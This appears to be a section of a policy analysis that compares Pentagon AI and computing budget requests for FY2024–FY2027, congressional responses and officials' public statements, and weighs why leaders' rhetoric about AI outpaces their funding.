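As far as the records show, the Pentagon got at least as much for AI development as it requested in both FY2024 and FY2026, and senators had been willing to add more. The requests therefore don't look inflated to allow for cuts. This also weakens the explanation that leaders wanted much more for AI but kept their requests modest because they knew Congress would refuse.

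### How much of the money became contracts

The Senate Appropriations Committee found that almost a year after the reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had obligated just 50 percent of the money it provided, a slower pace than for yearly appropriations. Democratic senators later cited the unused money when they questioned whether the Pentagon needed more.

The department had not committed nearly the full amount, although MeriTalk reports that Republicans criticized it for using all of the money in a single year. It may have assigned all of it to one year's plans. The 50 percent figure covers everything from warships to barracks. The rate for AI could have been much higher, because AI software can go under contract faster than a ship, or lower if offices were still deciding what to buy.

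Research money can also be spent on other things. During the 2025 shutdown, the Pentagon paid the troops with unspent research and shipbuilding funds, including some from the reconciliation law, according to Forecast International's *After the Shutdown* (2025). This doesn't suggest that leaders had lost faith in research.

The war with Iran put similar pressure on AI software in 2026. The Pentagon uses operation and maintenance (O&M) money to buy most of the software that commanders use, so the software competes with fuel and training for funds. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) describes how the war drained that account just as the White House ordered faster adoption of AI. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, but set aside none specifically for AI software. The closest item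 was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy".

Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military, so it would benefit from the extra budget line he wants. His point about the account is still a good one, because a commander who thinks AI will transform war may cut a software subscription in a month when flight hours have to come first.

Contract data could show how much AI the Pentagon actually buys, but the available studies measure something slightly different. According to a figure Lackey cites, less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars go to defense technology companies. Because this figure is based on the type of company rather than the technology bought, it presumably misses AI work at traditional contractors such as Lockheed Martin and includes ordinary hardware sold by startups.

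In Brookings' comparison of older and newer federal AI contracts, agencies had little time to commit money to contracts signed a few months before the count. They would therefore have committed a smaller share of the newer contracts' value even if they behaved exactly as before. The comparison gives good reason to distrust contract ceilings, but it covers the whole government and stops in 2023, so it can't show whether the Pentagon's actual AI spending has kept up with its requests since then.

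### The fiscal 2027 request in Congress

The $350 billion reconciliation request met opposition from senior Senate Republicans within two months. On 9 June 2026 Mitch McConnell, who leads the defense appropriations subcommittee, said another reconciliation bill was "really not an option". Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, agreed. Insinna (2026), in *'Not an option'*, points out that party leaders and the budget committees control reconciliation, not appropriators. Trump responded by calling on Republicans to pass the $350 billion immediately.

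By August, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had produced bills, and Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) found that none of the bills provided the reconciliation money. Republicans were working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defense, mainly to replace munitions used against Iran. The House passed a budget resolution for that amount in July, but the Senate postponed its vote.

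After Democrats won the House in November, Republicans had until early January to pass anything on their own. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). House Republicans told Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, that the bill had no chance of passing without spending cuts to pay for it. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, still called reconciliation an "option", but CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"* reports that he wasn't sure Republicans had the votes.

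Congress had also not finished work on the yearly part of the request. A stopgap was funding the government until 11 December, and Senator Mike Rounds expected another to last into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Todd Harrison, a defense budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve the full $1.15 trillion (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). He partly blamed Secretary Hegseth's combative manner and refusal to discuss the Iran war with lawmakers.

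Senate appropriators had meanwhile begun choosing which one-time requests to fund. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), its statement on the FY2027 bill, objects to using one-time money for lasting needs, partly because a stopgap spending bill does not extend programs funded that way. It calls the request to start multiyear missile contracts with such money "at best, a contradiction in terms". The statement is only a mid-November draft for the committee to debate, but it is the closest thing to a ranking of the one-time requests by people who could fund them.

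The draft would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the yearly budget. The table compares the amounts in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* with the amounts the Pentagon sought through reconciliation.

| Item | One-time request ($ billion) | Added to the Senate's yearly bill ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear munitions contracts | 43.4 | 40.6 | 93% |
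| Golden Dome missile defense | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) | 53.6 | 3.0 | 6% |

The $3 billion for DAWG would be 94 percent less than the request but still more than 13 times what the group received in FY2026, although the committee would spread the money across the services. These comparisons show how far the request had moved from what Congress was used to.

### What became of the computing money

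The Senate bill's main priorities don't include the $46 billion requested for computing. Besides the items in the table, the committee would move $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter and apparently about $2 billion for defenses against drones. That leaves roughly $8 billion of the $69 billion for everything else. Even if all of it went to computing, which is very unlikely, it would cover less than a fifth of the request.

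The other routes to funding look no better. Forecast International lists $30.5 billion for equipment under the secretary's office among the funds the Pentagon would lose without reconciliation, and nearly all of that must be for the "AI Arsenal". A stopgap spending bill would help only if Congress granted the program an exception, or "anomaly".

In late November the White House asked for such exceptions for 22 Pentagon programs. The examples in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) are $5 billion for Golden Dome, more than $21 billion for submarines, missiles, defenses against drones, and a new class of battleship. Computing isn't among these examples, though the White House said more Pentagon requests would follow. The emergency request in June mentioned "advanced computing", but as one of several items, including drones and satellites, that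 shared almost $12 billion.

Officials also seem to have put other priorities first when they discussed what to save. In September the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, told Breaking Defense that the department might move important one-time items into the yearly budget and put off others until FY2028 (*With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress*, 2026). He said it was too early to name the trade-offs, but the priorities he did mention were autonomous warfare, space and munitions.

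These choices are better evidence of officials' expectations than the original request, because officials were now competing for scarce money. The computing program would not have needed all of its money at once, and a fifth of that money was less than 4 percent of the annual request's increase over the FY2026 budget. Leaders who thought the computers would determine the balance of power had good reason to push for at least a first installment in the annual bill.

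But Pentagon leaders may have fought for the computing request in private, or planned to ask again in FY2028. They may also have concluded that companies would build the capacity anyway. As a rough guess, this apparent lack of a fight was 60 percent likely if they expected transformative AI and 75 percent likely if they did not. A reader who raised the probability that they expected it from 30 to 46 percent after seeing the request should then lower it to about 41 percent.

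Private data centers on military land are the obvious alternative to government-owned ones, but they face questions in Congress too. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House's defense spending bill requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases.

### Whether drones displaced traditional weapons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on 12 June. He said that if reconciliation failed, the department would "make other trade-offs" against "exquisite" weapons, meaning expensive traditional systems. It would have to decide how many of those to give up for cheap autonomous ones.

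Such cuts would be strong evidence, but Michael was speaking conditionally. In *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026), he compares the choice to balancing any other portfolio and admits that without the money the Pentagon would buy fewer autonomous systems and move more slowly. He may also have been warning members of Congress who like the traditional weapons.

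There was little sign of such a trade by early December. The White House requested exceptions to the stopgap for submarines and the new battleship, which are among the most exquisite weapons. Senate appropriators proposed nearly twice as much rescued money for the F-35 as for DAWG. They would fund some of their priorities by spreading the cost of submarines and other ships over more years, but the Navy would still get the ships, and most of the rescued money would go to missiles.

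Committees did make smaller changes in the direction Michael described. The Senate Armed Services Committee authorized an increase of more than $1 billion for unmanned vessels. It also removed $1 billion for the battleship and $2.4 billion for overhauling aircraft carriers, according to Forecast International. But an authorization provides no money, and nothing suggests that the committee cut carrier funds to build drones. House committees wanted to buy more crewed aircraft for the Army than the Pentagon had requested.

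Hegseth kept asking for extra money instead of proposing a swap. On 14 October he called for roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems, as a one-time investment. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion drone request but notes that how the two are related isn't established. They were more likely the same request, with the figure rounded, since both sums were for similar purposes and depended on reconciliation. Adding them would give over $100 billion for drones, which is almost certainly wrong.

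Lt. Gen. Steven Marks, who works on the drone effort, said in September that he didn't know whether DAWG, the drone office, would get its full $53.6 billion, but that its momentum would fade if it didn't get "something".

The department is still going ahead with its new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan of 30 November to have it operating by October 2027. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. This persistence fits a lasting interest in drones, but reorganizing offices is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a submarine.

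### Whose expectations the outcomes reveal

Money that Congress adds without being asked is evidence about the views of Congress. The clearest cases are the proposed $281 million for AI in FY2024 and the authorization of $1 billion more for unmanned vessels in FY2027. They suggest that some legislators wanted to move faster than the Pentagon did, but not that they expected general AI. A senator could support unmanned vessels because of China's navy, or because a shipyard in their state would build them.

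Money that Congress withholds is much harder to interpret. About 70 percent of the FY2027 reconciliation request would go to defense-wide accounts, for which CSIS found limited public detail. That gives the secretary's office flexibility and makes it harder for Congress to check what the money is for. A legislator who was sure that AI would transform war could still have refused to give $29.5 billion to a program with a one-paragraph public justification. Some legislators opposed the whole budget because of the Iran war, or opposed the one-time reconciliation bill because it would add to the national debt.

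The Pentagon's requests are therefore still the better evidence of what its leaders wanted, at least when they had to give something up to pay for it. The amounts that became law show what the Pentagon and Congress could agree on, which in FY2026 included somewhat more AI development than the Pentagon had requested. In the Senate's draft for FY2027, missiles appear to be the top priority, with drones far behind. But Congress never voted separately on the computing request, so its members haven't had to take a position on it.

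## Officials' statements set beside the money

Congress has not had to take a position on AI computing, but Pentagon leaders have made public claims about AI throughout this period. These claims are weaker evidence than budget requests, because an official gives up nothing by calling AI revolutionary. They are still worth comparing with the requests, because a budget line rarely shows what its backers expect and a large gap between the two needs an explanation.

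### What leaders said and what they requested

The Pentagon's news stories about two budget presentations, three years apart, show that what officials emphasize in public can differ from what they ask to fund. In March 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, called the FY2024 request "the most strategy aligned budget in history". The Department of Defense's *Lethal, Resilient, Agile Joint Force Basis for Defense Budget Request* covers her presentation at length, from fighters and submarines to a record space budget, but never mentions AI. In April 2026 Secretary Hegseth and his acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, presented the FY2027 request. Lopez (2026) reports in *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization* that Hurst singled out Golden Dome, "drone dominance and space superiority". That story doesn't mention AI either, although the request contained $46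 billion for AI computing.

Both stories are summaries, so the writers may have left out remarks the officials made about AI. But a reader relying on these stories alone would have missed the largest change between the two requests.

The Department of the Air Force describes the Pentagon's late-2023 AI adoption strategy as a way to maintain "decision superiority on the battlefield", which means understanding events and acting on them faster than an enemy can. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum's approach as "cautious governance first".

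Hegseth took a very different approach in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. He wrote that "speed wins" and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. In June President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A month later, in the Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), Hegseth asked senators for emergency money.

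| Date | Who | What they said about AI | Kind of claim | Money requested around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hicks | Nothing in the Pentagon's story | None | FY2024: $1.8 billion for AI |
| Late 2023 | Pentagon AI adoption strategy | It will help maintain "decision superiority" | Decisive in war | FY2025: $1.8 billion for AI |
| March 2024 | Hicks's Pentagon | It remains a top priority despite the spending cap | Priority | FY2025: $1.8 billion for AI |
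| October 2024 | Biden | Agencies should adopt it under careful rules | Priority | FY2026: no AI total |
| 2025 | Emil Michael | Up to 3 million staff should have AI tools | Priority | FY2026: no AI total |
| January 2026 | Hegseth | It will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" | Decisive in war | FY2027: $46.0 billion for computing, $12.5 billion for other AI and networking |
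| April 2026 | Hegseth and Hurst | Nothing in the Pentagon's story | None | The same FY2027 request |
| June 2026 | Trump | It will be "among the most transformative technologies to national security" | Decisive in war | Emergency request: $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" |
| July 2026 | Hegseth | This is the "last chance" to invest in technology, computing, AI and space | Decisive in war | The same emergency request |

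Biden's memorandum is hard to test against a budget because it came out three months before he left office, and the Trump administration reworked the FY2026 request that would normally have followed it. The memorandum's caution doesn't imply low expectations, since a government that expected AI to become very powerful would have good reason to write the rules before buying much of it.

The boldest claims and the largest requests both came in 2026. By then the leaders had also been replaced, and new leaders have a reason to portray the old ones as timid, so the timing may not reflect a change of mind about AI. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has stressed that the department used too little AI in the past.

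Hicks did fund one of the programs she announced, the drone program Replicator. The Mack Institute, a research center at the Wharton School, puts its funding at about $500 million, which is more than a quarter of the $1.8 billion AI total. This suggests that leaders in 2023 and 2024 could get substantial funding for a technology when they pushed for it.

### Priority, decisive in war, or general intelligence

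An official who calls AI a priority commits to very little. The Pentagon has dozens of priorities, and a program can be one of them while its funding stays flat, as AI funding did in FY2025.

The more specific claim that AI will be decisive in war appears in four of the nine rows. Hegseth gives a timeframe, "the next decade", which roughly matches the most ambitious of the three expectations described earlier, that general AI will transform war and the economy within about ten years. But he was writing about "AI-enabled warfare", and much of his plan concerns drone swarms, battle planning and simulation. Someone who expected AI to improve steadily at those jobs but never match people at most others could have written the same sentence.

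None of the nine rows contains a claim that AI is approaching general intelligence. No term like "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence" appears in Hegseth's strategy, his July statement, Trump's memorandum or the presidential order on AI that Trump signed three days before the memorandum. The closest statement is probably Hegseth's remark that frontier models "are becoming smarter and more robust every day". When he warned of an "exponential path" in July, he was describing how adversaries would outpace the United States, not how AI would improve.

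The Pentagon's main budget descriptions of AI also don't use AGI or a similar term, though the full budget books may well do so. The department referred to "AI/ML-enabled capabilities" for FY2024, an "overlaying capability" for FY2026, and an "AI arms race" for FY2027. Officials have given many more speeches and interviews than the table includes, and the January strategy has a classified annex.

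The absence of the term "AGI" is only slight evidence against high expectations. An official who expected AGI might still avoid the term in front of appropriators, who may associate it with company marketing or science fiction.

Trump's orders in the June memorandum may reveal more about his expectations than his wording does, and some are the kind that a leader who expected general AI would give. He told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI, including by vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats and improving security at data centers. He mentioned the danger of distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. He also ordered standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The memorandum specifies no funding for this work, so it is impossible to tell how much of it the government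 meant to do.

One sentence in Hegseth's strategy points slightly the other way: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its operators intend, though in a Pentagon memo it could also mean agreement between offices. If Hegseth meant the first, he was treating imperfect alignment as a tolerable risk, which is easier for someone who expects useful tools than for someone who expects machines that match people at nearly everything. But a leader who expected such machines might still accept the risk if he believed that losing the race would be worse.

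### The June 2026 directives and the emergency request

In June 2026 the White House issued two directives on AI and then, within three weeks, an emergency budget request with no line for AI software. Adam Lackey, a software executive, used the contrast to argue that the administration's AI strategy was unfunded. The documents support part of his argument.

In the first directive, an executive order of 2 June titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump praised faster AI adoption but gave orders mostly about security. Lackey's description of the order as "mandating rapid AI adoption and hardened cyber defense across the government" is more accurate about cyber defense than about adoption. Trump told the Pentagon to make defending its computer systems a priority within 30 days. He also had the National Security Agency lead classified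 tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and asked for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their wider release.

The memorandum of 5 June demanded rapid adoption. Trump told the national security agencies to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave them 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers. He also wanted a plan within 90 days for giving every agency enough computing power, including new high-security AI facilities. The work on facilities was "subject to the availability of appropriations", so it depended on Congress funding it.

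On 24 June the White House sent Congress the emergency request, which totaled $87.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) divides the Pentagon's $67.1 billion into ten items. The largest were $21.0 billion for munitions, $17.3 billion for operating costs and $12.1 billion for "other classified programs". None of the ten mentions AI. DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026) reports that the White House didn't name the programs that the $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" would fund.

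Hegseth's July statement suggests part of what the $5.1 billion was for. He grouped the request differently from the White House, putting $11.6 billion under drones, satellites, "advanced computing", cyber defenses and improvements to aircraft. In the White House's list, drones and the two satellite programs total $6.4 billion, and the $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" brings that to $11.5 billion. The advanced computing is therefore probably in that item, along with cyber defense and other work. Even if computing took all $5.1 billion, that would be only about a ninth of the $46 billion the Pentagon had requested for computing in April.

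#### Lackey's criticism

Lackey is the chief operating officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges the commercial interest. He fears that the Iran war will take money away from software in the operation and maintenance (O&M) account, so he wants Congress to add a line reserved for software. The Pentagon has tried a dedicated software appropriation only as a limited pilot. In May, Hurst put the cost of the war at $29 billion, and the head of the Navy was already cutting training exercises and flight hours.

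Much of the Pentagon's share of the emergency request was not for the war, which weakens one possible defense of the White House, that emergency requests are for wars. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) estimates that about $30 billion of that share was for the war, leaving some $37 billion for other things. It attributes only $0.5 billion of the "cybersecurity and autonomy" money to the war and concludes that the rest would probably develop future capabilities. The request also included $4 billion for two Space Force programs that otherwise depended on the uncertain reconciliation bill, so the White House was willing to use the emergency bill to rescue technology programs it favored.

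Lackey concedes two of the stronger objections to his argument, that emergency requests rarely contain narrow software lines and that the general relief for operating costs might have reached AI software anyway. He replies that commanders would probably spend unlabeled money on training and maintenance first. That is plausible, but commanders' priorities don't show whether the White House believed its own directives.

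He also notes that the administration could move money without a new law, including some of the 2025 reconciliation money. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* puts the department's share of that money at $152.3 billion, available until September 2029. Hegseth had named the reconciliation money in January as a way to pay for faster AI adoption, so his strategy had a source of funds before the June directives. But Congress had divided the money among 260 subsections of the law, which limited the department's flexibility in using it.

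*Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) put the FY2027 request for AI supercomputing at $29.5 billion. This request is weaker evidence against Lackey's statement because the money could not have paid for software subscriptions in the summer of 2026.

Timing probably explains more. The White House sent the request 19 days after the memorandum, and officials might not have known how much to ask for, since the computing plan was not due until early September and the new buying procedures not until early October. The "cybersecurity and autonomy" item also matches the executive order fairly well, since the order was mainly about cybersecurity.

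A line for AI software would have cost little. The roughly $240 million planned for the Maven licensing program in FY2026 equals less than 0.4 percent of the $67.1 billion. A similar sum for other AI software would have been easy for White House officials to add, but also easy to overlook. Lackey seems right that the omission made adoption harder, but it is poor evidence that leaders didn't care about AI.

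The emergency request may not be separate evidence. Olay (2026), in *Hegseth, Caine testify in support of supplemental budget request*, reports that Hegseth told senators its money was part of the $1.5 trillion already requested for FY2027. The Congressional Research Service found too little detail to check whether the two requests overlap.

### Three explanations for the gap

Leaders' statements about AI might go further than their spending for any of three reasons, each of which predicts a different pattern. Leaders may not believe what they say, they may expect industry to pay, or their budgets may take time to reflect their beliefs.

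**Officials may not believe what they say about AI.** If they talk about it mainly to win money, they should make their strongest claims when requesting funds and do little to protect AI when funds run short. Abou-Elias and Hartung come closest to this view among published critics. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, they call AI partly "a PR instrument in the quest for ever more of your tax dollars". But they also write that the Pentagon has "gone all in" on AI as a military tool, so they are not accusing its leaders of simple insincerity.

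Hegseth's "last chance" warning fits the pattern, because he gave it in support of a request that was mostly for munitions and operating costs, with at most a small share for computing. Oliverio reports that when he called for extra money in October, it was for autonomous and robotic systems. If he had thought in July that the country was about to miss its last chance on computing, he would presumably have kept asking for computing money.

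Leaders seem to believe that AI matters in war and to exaggerate the urgency when they testify. This explanation is more convincing than the claim that they use AI mainly to sell the budget. If that were their main purpose, they would have talked about AI at the budget's public launch in April, but the Pentagon's own story about the launch didn't mention it. Senior leaders also spent time and political effort on the dispute with Anthropic without gaining any money.

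One explanation is that officials expect industry to pay for developing AI. If so, they would speak confidently, spend little on developing models, and spend more on things that companies won't supply without a customer, such as secure data centers. Hegseth's strategy directly supports this explanation. He wrote that the department would use "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" going into American AI. He also wanted each new model in use within 30 days of its public release, which only makes sense for a buyer that expects others to build the models.

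The tiny first payments to frontier developers in 2025 fit officials' statements well. The computing request fits only in part, because the Pentagon could have leased more of the capacity. Michael has since said in a television interview that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*). The government could avoid that reliance by using several companies, without building everything itself.

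Private investment can't explain the missing software line. Companies may pay to develop software, but the Pentagon still has to buy it.

Budgets may lag behind leaders' beliefs. If so, funding should rise one or two budget requests after their statements change, and sooner where officials can avoid the normal process. Hegseth offered this explanation in July, when he complained about a "multi-year budget cycle" that adversaries do not follow. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists the "lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" among the weaknesses that military operations exposed in 2026.

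Some of the delay comes after Congress provides the money. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* asks why Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks while many Pentagon offices struggle to do so with far more time and money. Such delays could explain disappointing results, but they don't explain why a budget request would be small.

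In early 2026, the budget request seems to have followed official statements by only a few months. In December 2025 an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) called computing power the biggest constraint on the military's use of AI and said that progress would take more than "task forces and strategy documents". Hegseth promised "substantial resources" for computing in his January strategy, and the $46 billion request followed in April. The Pentagon may have settled on the sum before he wrote the strategy, in which case the promise did not come first. Either way, the department moved quickly once its leaders wanted the money.

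Hicks's Pentagon had time to respond to GPT-4 and found money for Replicator in roughly the same period, which makes it harder to attribute the flat AI total in FY2025 to the budget cycle. Officials attributed it to the spending cap, which limited total spending but did not delay it.

The table compares the three explanations on five cases.

| Case | Officials don't believe it | Industry will pay | Budgets lag |
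|---|---|---|---|
| Flat AI total, FY2025 | Possible | Fits | Fits poorly, since leaders had time to react |
| $8 million obligated to frontier developers, 2025 | Possible | Fits well | Fits partly, since the agreements were new |
| $46 billion computing request, April 2026 | Fits poorly | Fits partly | Fits, with a lag of months |
| No AI software line, June 2026 | Possible | Fits poorly | Fits partly, since the plans were not yet due |
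| Little visible defense of the computing money, autumn 2026 | Fits | Fits partly, since companies might build on Army land | Fits poorly |

Private investment is the best single explanation up to 2025, when the Pentagon could get the best models for almost nothing. It explains 2026 less well, because leaders asked for their own computers that year and then seemed to drop the request. The lag helps explain the spring of 2026 but not the autumn, when leaders had already stated their beliefs publicly and had several chances to act on them. Exaggeration best explains the autumn. When leaders had to choose priorities, they mostly named drones, munitions and space, and even the cuts to expensive weapons that Michael had brought up were meant to pay for cheap autonomous ones.

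Part of the gap may also come from reading too much into the statements. If "AI-first" means that every office should use commercial AI tools, it doesn't require a huge budget. The Pentagon made a one-time request of $500 million for the seven pace-setting projects. That is small compared with a promise to use the "full weight" of the department's resources, but it might be enough for software projects that rely on models other people have built.

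The FY2028 request should help distinguish between the explanations. If budgets were lagging, money for government computing should appear in the annual part of the request, where it would compete with ships and aircraft. If leaders expect industry to pay, the request should contain leases and usage fees. If the claims were mostly salesmanship, officials will probably repeat them while the computing money stays in one-time bills or disappears.
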